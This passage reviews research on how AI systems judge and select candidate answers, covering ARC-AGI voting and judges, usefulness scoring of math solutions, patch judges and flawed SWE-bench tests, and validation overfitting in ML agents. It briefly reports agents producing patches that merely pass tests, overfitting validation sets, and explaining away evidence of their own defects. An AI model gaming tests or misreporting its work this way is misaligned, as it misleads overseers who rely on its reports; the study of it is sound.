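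Discarding programs does not help to choose among those that remain. In one puzzle, an arithmetic rule and a geometric rule both fit the demonstrations, but only the geometric rule gave the right test output. All five programs from the first system used the arithmetic rule. Four of the five from the second system also used it, and one used the geometric rule. A vote among those five would have put the arithmetic answer first. The second system merged the four identical outputs, which left room for the geometric answer as its second guess. It had not identified which rule was right, and with only one guess it might well have failed.

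### Counting votes or reading the reasoning

Voting means submitting the output that the most candidates produce. It works only when wrong candidates make different mistakes. *Modality-Driven Search with Holistic Trace Judging for ARC-AGI-2* (Land, 2026) compares voting with judges that read the reasoning that led to each candidate.

Land's system uses GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 and Claude Opus 4.5, all from late 2025, to produce up to 29 candidates for each test grid. Eight come from reasoning about the grids as text, ten from looking at them as images and eleven from writing code. If the first eight agree strongly, the system generates no more. Three runs of GPT-5.2 then act as judges. Each judge sees every candidate's reasoning and output in a single prompt and picks a first choice, which earns 2 points, and a second choice, which earns 1. The two outputs with the most points become the system's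 two guesses.

The public evaluation set has 167 test grids, and at least one candidate was right for 144 of them. Submitting the two most common outputs would have solved 120, and the judges' choices solved 127. The best possible choices would therefore have solved 24 more grids than voting, and the judges achieved 7 of that 24, or 29%. They solved one more grid by combining parts of several wrong candidates into a correct answer.

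A gain of seven grids in a single run is small, and Land had tuned the system on the same public puzzles, so the advantage might shrink on new ones. The whole system scored 76.1% on the public set and 72.9% on a non-public set, though it ran without some of its coding tools on the non-public set.

The most common answers were wrong for all seven grids. In one, twelve candidates gave one wrong output, eight gave another, and only one candidate was right. The puzzle involves stamping a pattern at marked positions, and the demonstrations leave unclear what happens when a stamp would cross the edge of the grid. A judge identified this ambiguity and used its two guesses to cover both possibilities. It found where the rules differed, which a vote cannot do, but did not determine which rule was correct.

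In the 17 grids where the judges passed over a correct candidate, the test input often contained something the demonstrations had not shown. One puzzle's demonstrations show water flowing downwards, and its test grid adds walls that block the flow. Most candidates ignored the walls. The judge noted that most solvers had reached the same answer, and it discarded the outliers, including the correct one. Its prompt had warned that test grids often introduce new mechanics, but the warning did not help it recognise this one. Similarly, the agents in *OWE-Bench* that named a risk remained overoptimistic.

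Land also tried a judge that scored whether each candidate's reasoning was logical. It failed because a rule can follow logically from the demonstrations and still be wrong for the test grid.

### Simple rules and attempts to refute them

When candidates agreed strongly, they were usually right. Land's system stopped early on 37 grids because the first eight candidates agreed, and it solved 36 of them. In the other grid, a legend matched symbols to colours. Every model applied the legend as it had worked in the demonstrations, but its meaning was inverted in the test grid. Generating more candidates would probably not have helped, since they would all have applied the legend in the same way.

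The judges seem to have preferred the simpler rule in both the legend and the water puzzle, but they may have been following the majority, since the simpler rule was also the most common answer. Land picked these puzzles to illustrate failures, and similar reasoning may have succeeded on many others. To separate the two explanations, an experimenter would have to give a judge a simple rule and a complicated one that both fit the demonstrations, with equal numbers of candidates supporting each, and vary which one was correct. The test would also need to distinguish simplicity from generality. A rule that leaves the background colour open, like Ferré's, applies to more grids than one that fixes it as black, but it is not always shorter.

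Whether models try to refute their own rules is a separate question. A good test uses an input for which the rival rules give different outputs. In the number example, asking for the output at 3 would eliminate x² or 3x − 2, while asking again about 1 or 2 would eliminate neither. An agent that tested x² only on positive numbers would keep confirming it even if the real rule were x × |x|, which differs only for negative numbers.

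In ARC-AGI-1 and 2, a solver cannot ask for another example. It can only check its rule against the demonstrations it used to find that rule. Moghe and Chin's second system makes more of these checks than their first. When a program keeps failing, the agent can start two new explorers, giving them mainly a list of the rules it has already rejected. The system solved 45 puzzles that the first missed, and the winning run used new explorers in 31 of them.

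This suggests that a record of refuted rules is useful, but the second system also cost about two and a half times as much per puzzle, and some of the gain may come from the extra attempts. The agent looked for a new rule only after a demonstration had refuted the old one. If a wrong rule fit every demonstration, the run ended immediately, so the system had no way to reject it.

ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, gives agents much more freedom to test their ideas. It places them in small games whose rules and goal they must learn by acting. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes agents that test a hypothesis with a short series of actions and record which rules they have confirmed and which they have ruled out. The system scored 75.56 on the contest's public leaderboard, but that score reflects many design choices, so it does not show how much the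 record of refuted rules contributed.

Scores on all these puzzles have risen quickly. The winner of the 2025 contest solved 24% of the private ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, according to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), the organisers' technical report. Faisal (2026) reports in *ARC Prize 2026* that the winning score in December 2026 was 91.25% and that four teams passed 85%. Frieder's entry for ARC-AGI-2 scored 87.22 on the public leaderboard. It uses independent agents to write and test programs, and another to inspect their solutions and revise the outputs.

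Progress on ARC-AGI-3 has been faster still. In spring 2026, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 scored below 1%, according to The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors*. Faisal reports that Claude Fable 5.2 had reached 81.2% in the standard set-up by December. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% in the same set-up, and 100% with software that lets it carry its reasoning from one move to the next. ARC Prize plans a fourth version for early 2027.

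Models can therefore now find the rules of most of these puzzles and games. The scores do not show how much of the improvement comes from proposing better rules and how much from choosing better among them, and an agent can win a game without ever trying to disprove its own hypothesis. The error rates from Land and from Moghe and Chin are for older models, so they probably overstate how often current systems choose the wrong rule on ARC-AGI-1 and 2.

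### Scoring a solution by what it helps to solve

In research mathematics, a judge may have no examples to test a solution on and no way to check its final answer. *Judging What We Cannot Solve* (Son, Yang and colleagues, 2026) proposes scoring a solution by whether it helps a model solve related problems with known answers. A correct solution should contain a method that also works on those problems, while a wrong one should mislead the model or give it nothing to use.

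The procedure starts with a hard problem and several candidate solutions. An expert writes one or two variants of the problem that rely on the same idea and are, where possible, slightly easier. The researchers put the original problem and one candidate solution into a model's prompt, ask it to solve a variant, and check its answer. They repeat this many times for each variant. The candidate's score is

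usefulness = average share of correct answers across the related problems

If the model solved a variant in 40 of 64 attempts with solution A in its prompt, and in 12 of 64 with solution B, A would score 0.63 and B 0.19. This scoring doesn't require the model to judge whether either solution is correct.

The answer to one problem turns out to be the number of certain "cells" in an algebraic structure, which is 11,504. A wrong solution gets as far as the cells but then counts a different kind of object, which gives 170. A related problem is the same question about another structure, and a model that copies the wrong solution's method should get that problem wrong too.

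Son and colleagues tested the idea on 70 problems written by mathematicians, with 122 variants. For each original problem they collected nine solutions written by language models (four correct and five incorrect) and one written by an expert. People checked the model-written solutions. A random pick from the nine would be correct 44% of the time. For comparison, the same models acted as ordinary judges, scoring each solution from 1 to 10. Both methods used 64 runs and about the same amount of text.

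| Model | Top pick correct, ordinary judge | Top pick correct, related problems | Pairwise accuracy, ordinary judge | Pairwise accuracy, related problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | 72.1% | 74.6% | 69.0% | 79.2% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 67.2% | 76.3% | 71.4% | 79.6% |
| Qwen3-30B | 61.3% | 75.8% | 65.8% | 76.2% |
| Qwen3-235B | 62.6% | 73.4% | 69.5% | 71.4% |

Pairwise accuracy compares a correct solution with an incorrect one and gives partial credit for ties. The new method did better on both measures for every model. With at most 70 problems, a nine-point difference in the top pick is about six problems, so the consistency across models is more convincing than any single figure.

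Ordinary judges did especially badly with the experts' solutions, which were often terse. As a judge, GPT-OSS-120B scored the expert's solution above the average wrong one on only 49% of problems. Scoring solutions by their usefulness on related problems raised this to 83%. This method was also less likely to overrate polished but wrong solutions. Of the 112 wrong solutions that GPT-OSS-120B scored above average as a judge but below average on usefulness, 80 left out steps needed to reconstruct the argument.

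The same strictness can also lower the scores of correct solutions. With Qwen3-235B, 52% of correct solutions written by language models had above-average usefulness scores, while 90% scored above average under the ordinary judge. The two scores partly complement each other, so combining them helps. For Qwen3-235B, a simple statistical model using both classified 79.7% of solutions correctly, compared with 72.7% using the usefulness score alone and 66.7% using the judge's score alone.

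The related problems must also be the right difficulty. If they are too easy, the model solves them whatever is in its prompt, and if they are too hard, it fails regardless. On contest problems, which were much easier than the research ones, the ordinary judge's top pick was correct 93.5% of the time, compared with 85.6% for the new method's. A stronger model would need harder related problems, so the same set can stop being useful as models improve.

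Suitable problems are expensive. Son and colleagues paid experts about $600 for each original problem with its variants and solutions. They also generated related problems automatically for graduate-level questions taken from mathematics papers. Using these generated problems, GPT-OSS-20B's top pick was correct 72% to 79% of the time, compared with 43% to 45% for the ordinary judge. This result is weaker than the one based on expert checks because language models supplied both the reference answers and the verdicts on the candidate solutions. If the models that write the reference answers share a misconception, a solution could score well because it contains the same misconception.

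A solution's usefulness can differ from its correctness in other ways. A solution with a sound method and a slip in its last line may help as much as a perfect one, while a correct solution that exploits a peculiarity of the original problem may not help at all. A related problem can expose an error only if the error changes the answer to that problem. The solution that gave 170 had treated two different counts as equal, so it would look good on any related problem where they were equal.

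## Judging code that passes the tests it was given

Like the related problems in mathematics, software tests miss any error that does not change their results. Suppose an agent has to write a function that recognises leap years. Its three tests check that 2000 and 2024 are leap years and that 2023 is not. This function passes all three:

```
def is_leap(year):
    return year in (2000, 2024)
```

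It gives the wrong answer for every other leap year, and anyone who reads it can see that it only memorises the tested inputs. The next version also passes, but its error is harder to see:

```
def is_leap(year):
    return year % 4 == 0
```

This function is right for every year from 1901 to 2099 but wrong for 1900, because a century year is a leap year only if it is divisible by 400. A judge that knows the calendar rule could reject both functions by reading them, although both pass every test.

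*On the Reliability of LLM-Based Vulnerability Patching Benchmarks* (Le, Shi and Xing, 2026) describes a real bug in the programming language PHP. Its range function, which lists the values between two endpoints, crashed on the input range(9.9, []). The developers' patch repaired the faulty type check, while a more defensive patch raised an error. Both stopped the crash and passed PHP's existing tests, but the defensive patch also rejected range(9.9, '0'), a mix of number and text that PHP should accept.

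### SWE-bench Verified

Much of the research on judging patches uses SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real bug reports and feature requests, called issues, from open-source Python projects. An agent gets the text of the issue and the project's code from before the fix. The benchmark then runs two sets of hidden tests on the agent's patch. One set fails on the old code and should pass once the issue is fixed. The other set, the regression tests, passes on the old code and should still pass. The tests come from the project developers' own change, so they were written to confirm one particular fix.

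OpenAI created SWE-bench Verified in 2024, after experts had reviewed 1,699 problems from the original SWE-bench and removed the faulty ones. In February 2026 it stopped reporting scores on the benchmark. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) gives two reasons. The first is that some tests reject correct patches. Engineers audited 138 problems that OpenAI's o3 model did not solve reliably and found serious flaws in the tests or descriptions of at least 59.4%. The share among all 500 problems is probably lower, because the audit covered only problems that o3 had trouble with, but the flawed problems it found make up 16% of the benchmark.

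The second reason is contamination, meaning that the problems or their solutions were in the models' training data. For some tasks, GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash could each reproduce the developers' fix or the exact wording of the problem. Contamination matters for judges too, because a judge that has memorised the developers' fix can compare a patch with it.

OpenAI recommended a harder benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, but withdrew that advice after a second audit. *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's 731 public tasks are broken. Overly strict tests were again a common fault, but the human reviewers named tests that check too little as the main problem in 9.4% of tasks.

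### How many accepted patches are wrong

An agent usually has no test for a new issue, so many systems ask a model to write one and use it to choose or improve patches. Ahmed, Ganhotra and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating Test Overfitting on SWE-bench*, measured how reliable these tests are, using 449 SWE-bench tasks and two older models. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 229 patches passed the model-written test, but 50 (21.8%) of those failed the benchmark's hidden tests. With GPT-4o, 58 of the 176 patches that passed the model-written test (33%) failed the hidden tests.

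They then had Claude try to repair the 220 patches that had failed the model-written test. Claude could see the test and revise either the patch or the test up to 15 times. After these revisions, 22 patches passed, but 14 of them failed the hidden tests, which raised the overall failure rate to 25.5%. One issue was that a web page showed JSON, a data format, in Python's notation. The revised patch converted values to valid JSON, as the model-written test required, but showed nothing for a value that JSON cannot represent, a case the hidden tests also checked.

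This evidence against showing models the tests is weaker than it first appears, because the 22 patches came from tasks the model had already got wrong once, which were probably harder, and because the revisions solved a net five more tasks. Telling the model whether its patch had passed, without showing it the test, did not clearly help either. Still, the results suggest that a patch that passes after being revised against a test deserves less trust than one that passes at the first attempt. Of the patches that passed at the first attempt, 78% also passed the hidden tests, compared with 36% of those that passed later.

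The benchmark's own tests also accept wrong patches. *SWE-ABS* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) strengthened them in two stages. GPT-5 first wrote tests for the lines of code that each fix affects. It then wrote plausible but wrong patches and added a test to reject each one that passed. The 30 best systems on the public leaderboard had produced 11,041 patches that passed the original tests. The stronger tests rejected 2,184 of them, or 19.8%. The leading system's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%, and it dropped from first place to fifth.

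One of those issues concerned how Django, a web framework, passes a database password to another program. That program accepts only text, so the developers' fix converts the password to text first. The original test used a password that was already text, so 25 patches without the conversion passed. They would fail with a numeric password.

Yu and colleagues read 100 of the rejected patches and attributed 47 to faulty logic and 35 to incomplete fixes that missed edge cases. Most of the errors therefore resembled the second leap-year function more than the first. The researchers suspect that training that rewards passing tests encourages such patches.

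The figure of one in five depends on whether the new tests are fair. GPT-5 wrote them with access to the developers' fix, and in 53 tasks they required something specific to that fix. Yu and colleagues corrected those tests. Leaving out the 53 tasks lowers the rejected share to 15%.

Another audit shows how hard it can be to tell whether a patch is wrong. PatchDiff, a study reviewed in *Patch Correctness in Automated Program Repair* (Wu, Feng and colleagues, 2026), looked for inputs on which accepted patches behave differently from the developers' fixes. It found such inputs for 260 of 877 patches. People examined 77 of the suspicious patches and judged 22 incorrect and 4 correct, but could not decide about the other 51.

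### What the judge can see

Judging is hardest when the model sees only the issue and the patch. *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents* (2026) uses this set-up and asks a model for the probability that the patch resolves the issue. According to *Dockerless* (2026), most judges trained for this purpose also work from a fixed prompt. *Dockerless* instead lets its judge search the project's code with tools before it decides.

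A judge sometimes can't tell whether a patch works without seeing the rest of the code. *Agentic Code Reasoning* (Ugare and Chandra, 2026) compares two patches meant to print a year as two digits. One calls a function named format, and Python's built-in function of that name would work. But the file being patched defines its own format function, which expects a date instead of a number, so the patch crashes.

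The main experiment also gave the judge the developers' fix as a reference solution. It used 100 patches that had passed the benchmark's tests and 100 that had failed, all written by one agent. The judge, which could not run the project's code, had to say whether each patch would get the same test results as the reference.

| What the judge had | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
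| Issue, patch and reference | 80.0% | 86.0% |
| The same, plus the full text of the changed files | 82.0% | 87.5% |
| The whole project and the hidden tests | 84.5% | 87.0% |
| The same, plus a template for its reasoning | 91.5% | 93.0% |

The template made the judge state what each patch changes, trace what happens in each test and cite the code as evidence. Access to the project and the tests barely improved Opus 4.5's judgments until it also had the template.

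The 93% comes from a much easier task than the one an agent faces when it judges its own patches, because the judge had the reference patch and the hidden tests, and an agent at work has neither. The judge could see the correct behaviour in the reference instead of having to work it out. A simple program that used no language model and only measured how similar the two patches were as text was right 73% of the time, though Ugare and Chandra chose its cut-off on the same patches. The judge could also read the hidden tests, so it only had to predict their results.

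The experiment also counts a patch as correct if it passes the benchmark's tests. A judge that correctly rejected one of the 25 password patches would therefore lose a point. The 93% measures how well the judge predicted the test results. Such predictions are useful for avoiding test runs, but the figure doesn't show that the judge can find wrong patches that the tests miss.

The template raised Opus 4.5's accuracy from 78% to 89% on a harder set of 170 pairs, many of them chosen because the patches looked alike but had different test results. With the template, the judge took almost three times as many steps. In about half of the remaining errors, it missed a difference in behaviour. In the main experiment, it sometimes found a real difference but wrongly dismissed it as irrelevant, much as coding agents explain away evidence of their own defects.

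Information about the intended behaviour also helps agents that write patches. *SWE-Proof* (2026) pairs the 500 SWE-bench Verified tasks with formal specifications, which are mathematical statements of what the code must do. Agents resolved 95.1% of the tasks with a correct specification and 85.0% without one. Agents did no better than this baseline when asked to write their own specification and check their code against it, probably because such a specification, like an agent's own tests, repeats the agent's misreadings of the task.

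Wu and colleagues' benchmark, SWEPatchTest, checks model-written tests against large pools of patches. With the best set-up, the tests failed on the old code and passed on the developers' fix in 59% of tasks, but they also accepted every sampled correct patch and rejected every incorrect one in only 9%. This second standard is strict because one mistake on any patch fails the whole task. Still, the results show that a test can detect the original bug and be poor at telling correct patches from incorrect ones.

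### Choosing among several patches

In *LLM-as-a-Verifier*, Kwok, Li and colleagues (2026) tested a judge that had neither a reference solution nor the hidden tests. The judge was given the task and the full record of two agents' work, including the commands they ran and the results. It rated each record on three criteria: whether the work met the requirements, whether the output had the right form and whether the logs showed signs of failure.

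An ordinary judge writes down a single rating. Before it does so, however, the language model assigns a probability to every possible rating, and Kwok and colleagues used all of these:

score = sum of (each rating × its probability)

If the model gives a 60% probability to a rating of 5 and 40% to a rating of 4, this judge records 0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 4 = 4.6, whereas an ordinary judge records 5. The final score is the average over the three criteria and eight repetitions.

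The finer scores matter most when two candidates look almost equally good. In one task, agents had to speed up a slow database query without changing its results. One agent waited five minutes for the original query to finish and compared its output with that of the new query. Another never made this comparison on the real database, and its query was wrong. Over 100 repetitions, an ordinary judge with a five-point scale preferred the correct query 12 times and scored the two equally 88 times. Breaking the ties at random would have made it right about 56 times. Using the probabilities on the same scale made it right 69 times, and a 20-point scale raised this to 77.

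For SWE-bench Verified, Kwok and colleagues collected three patches for each task, one each from Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Flash and MiniMax M2.5. A random pick solved 76.1% of tasks on average, the judge's pick solved 78.2%, and an oracle would have solved 84.4%. The share of the oracle's gain was therefore

(78.2 − 76.1) ÷ (84.4 − 76.1) = 2.1 ÷ 8.3 = 25%

Out of 500 tasks, a random pick would have solved about 380, the judge solved 391 and the oracle would have solved 422. The simpler rule of always submitting the patch from Claude Opus 4.5, the best of the three models, would have solved 384 (76.8%). The judge solved seven more than that, only 18% of the possible gain over this rule, and in a single experiment the difference could partly be luck.

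The judge did better on Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of tasks that agents carry out by typing commands. All five candidates for each task came from GPT-5.5, so the judge could not simply pick the best model. The candidates averaged 83.1%, the judge's picks scored 86.5% and the oracle would have scored 92.1%. The judge therefore achieved 38% of the possible gain, compared with 34% for picking by the provided score on the software tasks in *OWE-Bench*.

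Both experiments used Gemini 2.5 Flash as the judge. It is older than all the models that wrote the candidates, so a current model might do better. The results show that a judge can improve the choice of candidate without running any tests of its own, though this one missed most of the possible gain.

### When most of the patches are wrong

A judge's accuracy on a balanced sample is a poor guide to its value when correct and incorrect patches are not equally common. Suppose a judge approves 93% of correct patches and rejects 93% of incorrect ones. If one in five patches is wrong, as Yu and colleagues found among accepted patches, about 98% of the patches it approves will be correct. If 84% are wrong, only about 72% will be.

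The second case is realistic for some repair tools. *Unveiling Practical Shortcomings of Patch Overfitting Detection Techniques* (Williams, Avraam and colleagues, 2026) tested detectors of overfitted patches on two collections of patches for bugs in Java programs. The first contained 819 patches from ten traditional repair tools, of which 129 (16%) were correct. The second contained 170 patches from RepairLLaMA, a language model fine-tuned to repair code, of which 63 (37%) were correct. Earlier studies had often mixed patches from different sources or added human-written ones, which made correct patches more common in their data than in practice.

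The best detector, LLM4PatchCorrect, uses a language model to classify patches. It correctly classified 80% of the patches from traditional tools, less than the 84% it would have got by rejecting every patch. It caught 87% of the bad patches but also rejected more than half of the good ones, and 40% of the patches it approved were correct. Of the RepairLLaMA patches it approved, 49% were correct, not much better than the 37% that a developer would get by accepting everything.

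Williams and colleagues also compared the detectors with a developer who reads the patches in random order until a correct one turns up. If K of N patches are correct, the chance of finding at least one after reading n is

chance = 1 − (ways to choose n of the N − K wrong patches) ÷ (ways to choose n of all N patches)

If two of five patches are correct, reading two at random has a 1 − 3/10, or 70%, chance of finding at least one correct patch. Random reading did better than the detectors in 71% to 96% of cases, depending on the detector. It is hard to beat because there are often few patches to read. In an earlier experiment with traditional tools, a tool that produced any patches for a bug typically produced two different ones. With so few patches, the harm of discarding the only correct one outweighs the benefit of saving a few minutes of reading.

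Detectors themselves can also fail to generalise. Wu and colleagues report that when other researchers tried nine of them on 1,988 patches from a new repair tool, only 83 of which were correct, the ones that relied on similarity or training data got worse. A current frontier model would probably do better than any of these detectors, so their results don't show the limit of what such a model could do. But it would still need testing as a judge on correct and incorrect patches in their natural proportions.

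### When the hidden tests are wrong

A judge may also be right to approve a patch that fails the hidden tests. In one SWE-bench Verified task, Django's date selector crashed when someone submitted an enormous year. The only requirement in the issue is that the selector should not crash, but the hidden test requires it to return exactly the text "0-0-0". A patch that returns the submitted values, as the selector already does for other invalid dates, fixes the crash but fails the test.

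Aggarwal and Hu (2026), in *Spec-Test Coverage Gap*, call tests overspecified if they would reject some reasonable correct fixes. To find such tests, they gave Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol the issue and tests for each task and asked whether every reasonable correct fix would pass. They flagged a task only if both models answered no. On 206 tasks with known answers, this procedure caught 89% of the overspecified ones and wrongly flagged 4% of the others. Those 206 tasks were clear cases, so accuracy may be lower on borderline ones.

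The procedure flagged 23% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified and 35% of the public tasks in SWE-bench Pro. On Verified, the top 30 systems solved an average of 31% of the flagged tasks and 88% of the rest. That difference alone doesn't prove that the tests are unfair, because the models might just have flagged hard tasks.

Aggarwal and Hu therefore had Claude Opus 5.5 loosen the flagged requirements and reran the 2,186 patches that had failed on those tasks, of which 61% now passed. Loosening any test lets more patches through, so they also forced the model to loosen tests that neither judge had flagged, and 29% of the failed patches on those tasks passed. When they let the model decide whether a test needed loosening, without showing it the judges' findings, 49% passed on the flagged tasks and none on the others. This is good evidence that the flags identify a real problem, although the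 model that loosened the tests was also one of the two judges.

The 61% is an upper limit on how many of these patches are correct, because some may be wrong in a way the loosened test no longer checks. If all of them were correct, each of the top 30 systems would gain between 33 and 60 tasks.

Mistakes in running the tests can also make a good patch look bad. Nafis (2026), in *Decided or Open?*, measured this in an archive of repairs to Java programs by looking at patches where a language model had reproduced the developers' fix exactly. These copies should always pass. On bugs where both GPT-4 and RepairLLaMA had produced copies, the archive recorded 33.5% of GPT-4's copies as failures but only 2.5% of RepairLLaMA's. A judge that correctly approved all of them would seem much less accurate on GPT-4's patches.

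These faults limit how well any judge can score on SWE-bench Verified. Where the hidden tests require an unstated detail, part of the oracle's gain in Kwok and colleagues' experiment may have come from choosing the patch that happened to guess it. The two studies of the top 30 systems, which together submitted about 15,000 patches, give a rough estimate of the problem's size. Yu and colleagues rejected 2,184 patches that the benchmark had accepted, and Aggarwal and Hu's looser tests accepted 1,331 that it had rejected. If both counts were right, a judge that was right about every patch would disagree with the benchmark on about 3,500 of them, and its measured accuracy would be only 77%. Both counts are probably somewhat too high, which would make the true ceiling higher. To score above that ceiling, a judge would also have to predict the tests' mistakes, which is much easier for one that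 can read the tests.

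## Selecting machine-learning models by their validation scores

An agent that trains a model can make a reliable test by setting aside part of its data, whereas an agent that fixes a bug may have no such test for its patch. The agent usually writes a program that trains a model on some of the data and scores it on the rest. It uses this validation score to revise the program, then trains again, and when time runs out it submits the candidate with the highest score. Because each round can take hours, Zheng and colleagues had models predict which of two programs was stronger without running either, but most systems run their candidates.

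The selected model's validation score tends to overestimate how well it will do on new cases, even when those cases come from the same source as the validation data, because the agent picked that model for scoring well.

### How luck inflates the winning score

Suppose an agent trains 100 models that are all equally good, each with a true accuracy of 80%, and scores them on 1,000 validation items. Chance alone makes their observed accuracies vary, with a standard deviation of

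√(0.8 × 0.2 ÷ 1,000) = 0.0126, or about 1.3 points

About two thirds of the models will therefore score between 78.7% and 81.3%. The highest of 100 independent draws from a bell curve lies on average 2.5 standard deviations above the mean, so the expected score of the winner is

80 + 2.5 × 1.26 = 83.2%

The winner is still an 80% model. The agent has lost nothing by choosing it, but its score is about 3 points too high.

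The highest validation score among several models tends to overstate how good that model is, an effect statisticians call the winner's curse. Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, give the top score's expected lead as 1.03 standard deviations for four candidates and 1.77 for 16. The lead then grows slowly, reaching about 3.2 for 1,000 candidates. Quadrupling the number of validation items halves the standard deviation.

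Chance errors in real candidates' validation scores are correlated, because the candidates resemble each other and are tested on the same items. An unusually easy validation set raises all their scores together, which doesn't help one candidate beat another. If half of the error variance is shared, the expected inflation in the example falls from 3.2 to 2.2 points.

Candidates also differ in quality, so part of the winner's lead is usually real:

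real part of the lead = s² ÷ (s² + e²)

Here s is the standard deviation of the true accuracies and e is the standard deviation of the luck. If s is 1 point and e is 1.26, 38% of a candidate's lead over the average score would be real, on average. The best of 100 candidates would lead by about 4.0 points, of which 1.6 would be real. An oracle that knew the true accuracies would gain 2.5 points, so picking by validation score would achieve 62% of the oracle's gain. Picking this way is well worth doing, even though the winner's score is a poor forecast of its true accuracy.

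The inflation can be very large when there is little validation data. Hu and Tang had small Qwen models rewrite their own instructions and keep a rewrite if it scored better on a fixed set of items. The final score exceeded accuracy on held-out items by 13 to 20 points when the set had 16 items, and by 1 to 5 points when it had 256. Scoring the first and latest instructions on 64 unused items removed the average bias from the reported gain, though single estimates were still off by about 6 points. These loops revised instructions instead of training code, but they kept whatever scored better in the same way.

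### When revision adds real overfitting

Repeated revision can do more than inflate a score, because the agent builds each new candidate using what it learned about the validation data from earlier scores. As an extreme example, if 100 programs answered 1,000 yes-or-no validation questions by tossing a coin, the best would score about 54%.

The agent then reverses the answers of every program that scored below 50% and combines all 100 by majority vote. Each program is now right slightly more often than wrong on the validation items, and the majority vote is right on about 60% of them. On new items, the majority vote is still right only half the time. The agent never saw the correct answers, but the 100 scores gave it enough information to fit the validation set.

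No sensible agent would do exactly this, but one that keeps adjusting the weights of an ensemble (a group of models whose predictions it combines) against the same validation set does something similar on a smaller scale.

*VideoHarness-SRSI* (2026) gives some evidence that revision has this effect. Agents revised the software around a video-understanding model. Eighteen hand-written versions scored about the same on validation and held-out data, while 281 versions from the agents' searches scored 2.0 to 3.2 points higher on validation data than on held-out data, depending on how much feedback the agents got. These gaps are averages over all versions, so picking the top scorer cannot fully explain them, although later versions may have built on earlier ones that scored well by chance. The gap for the top scorers rose from 3.7 to 5.5 points as the feedback became richer, but that increase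 is within the margin of error.

### Kaggle competitions as a test of agents

Kaggle is a website where people compete to build the most accurate predictive models. *MLE-bench* (Chan, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2024) turns 75 past Kaggle competitions into a benchmark for agents. An agent gets a competition's description and data and has up to 24 hours to submit predictions for a hidden test set. It wins a medal if its score would have earned one against the human competitors.

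Human competitors on Kaggle can often submit several times a day and see a score on part of the test data. Chan and colleagues gave agents only a tool that checks a submission's format, so the agents had to judge their candidates with their own validation data. The best system in 2024, OpenAI's o1-preview with software called AIDE, won medals in 16.9% of competitions.

*AI Research Agents for Machine Learning* (Toledo, Hambardzumyan and colleagues, 2025) measured how much performance such systems lose through their choice of candidate. The experiments used 22 of the easier competitions and mostly the model DeepSeek R1. The agents draft several programs, then repeatedly pick promising ones to repair, improve or combine. Each program is scored by five-fold cross-validation, which divides the data into five parts, holds out each part in turn and averages the five results. At the end, the agent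 submits the program with the highest score.

Toledo and colleagues then chose the final program from the same searches by its test score. This raised the share of runs that won a medal by 9 to 13 percentage points according to their summary, or 9 to 11.6 according to the detailed results. Selecting by validation score had therefore caused a large loss, given that the best agent won medals in about 47% of runs. They also ran searches that used test scores throughout. For two of the four agents, this did no better than using test scores only for the final choice, so those agents were already producing good enough candidates but failing to pick them.

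Part of the 9 to 13 points comes from luck in the test scores, which no real judge can foresee. A little luck is enough to win a medal for a program that would otherwise just miss one. Toledo and colleagues also found that submitting the top three programs by validation score, and counting the best of them, raised performance by about 10%. The best program was therefore often near the top of the list.

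Longer searches made the problem worse. In 90-hour searches, one agent's medal rate peaked at about 53% and then fell, and another's began to fall after about 50 hours. Both agents' validation scores kept rising, and Toledo and colleagues attributed the decline in medal rates to overfitting.

### AIRA2 and the hidden validation set

In March 2026, many of the same researchers at Meta tested that explanation in *AIRA2* (Hambardzumyan, Baldwin and colleagues, 2026). They suspected that the scores had been unreliable. In the earlier systems, each program could split the data in its own way and report its own score, so an easy split or a mistake in the scoring code could put a poor program at the top.

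One real example comes from a competition to predict which of two chatbot answers people preferred, or whether the answers tied. An agent's program stored the correct outcomes as words but set the scoring function to look for the numbers 0, 1 and 2. The function found no matches, so it returned an error of zero, a perfect score, whatever the model predicted. A search that relied on this score would permanently keep the program as its best candidate.

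AIRA2 takes the scoring away from the agents. Before the search starts, the researchers divide the labelled data at random into three parts, which stay the same for every candidate and every run:

| Part | Share of the data | Use | What the agents see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | 80% | Fitting models | Everything |
| Search | 10% | Scoring each candidate during the search | Only the score |
| Final choice | 10% | Picking the submission after the search | Neither the answers nor the score |

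A separate program runs every candidate and calculates its scores. Eight agents work at once, each with its own graphics processor. Whenever an agent is free, the system gives it an earlier program to improve, or two to combine, favouring those that score well on the search part.

Hambardzumyan and colleagues ran AIRA2 on 30 MLE-bench competitions, three times each, with Google's Gemini 3.0 Pro. They also ran a version in which the agents scored their own programs as before. They mainly measured percentile rank, where 100 is first place among the human competitors and 0 is last.

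| | 3 hours | 24 hours | 72 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIRA2 | 59.9 | 71.8 | 76.0 |
| Agents score their own programs | 43.4 | 56.8 | 56.3 |
| Difference | 16.5 | 15.0 | 19.7 |

Hambardzumyan and colleagues give the improvement in their text as 13.0 points at 24 hours and 18.4 at 72 hours, but their table of results implies 15.0 and 19.7. The discrepancy doesn't affect the conclusion, because even the smaller figures in the text are more than twice the standard error of a difference, which is about 5.5 points given a standard error of about 4 for each average.

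With the new scoring, performance kept improving for the full 72 hours. An oracle choosing by test score would have done only about 4 percentile points better at 24 hours, and the gap was slightly smaller at 72. This gap isn't directly comparable to the earlier 9 to 13 points, which refer to medal rates on other competitions.

Hambardzumyan and colleagues conclude that noisy evaluation, rather than memorised data, caused the earlier decline. Programs chosen by search score kept improving on the test set as the search went on, whereas overfitting to the search data should have made them worse. Choosing programs by their scores on the untouched final part instead made little difference. The results at three hours also support this conclusion, because the new scoring already gave a gain of 16.5 points when the agents had had little time to overfit.

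### What the AIRA2 experiment leaves open

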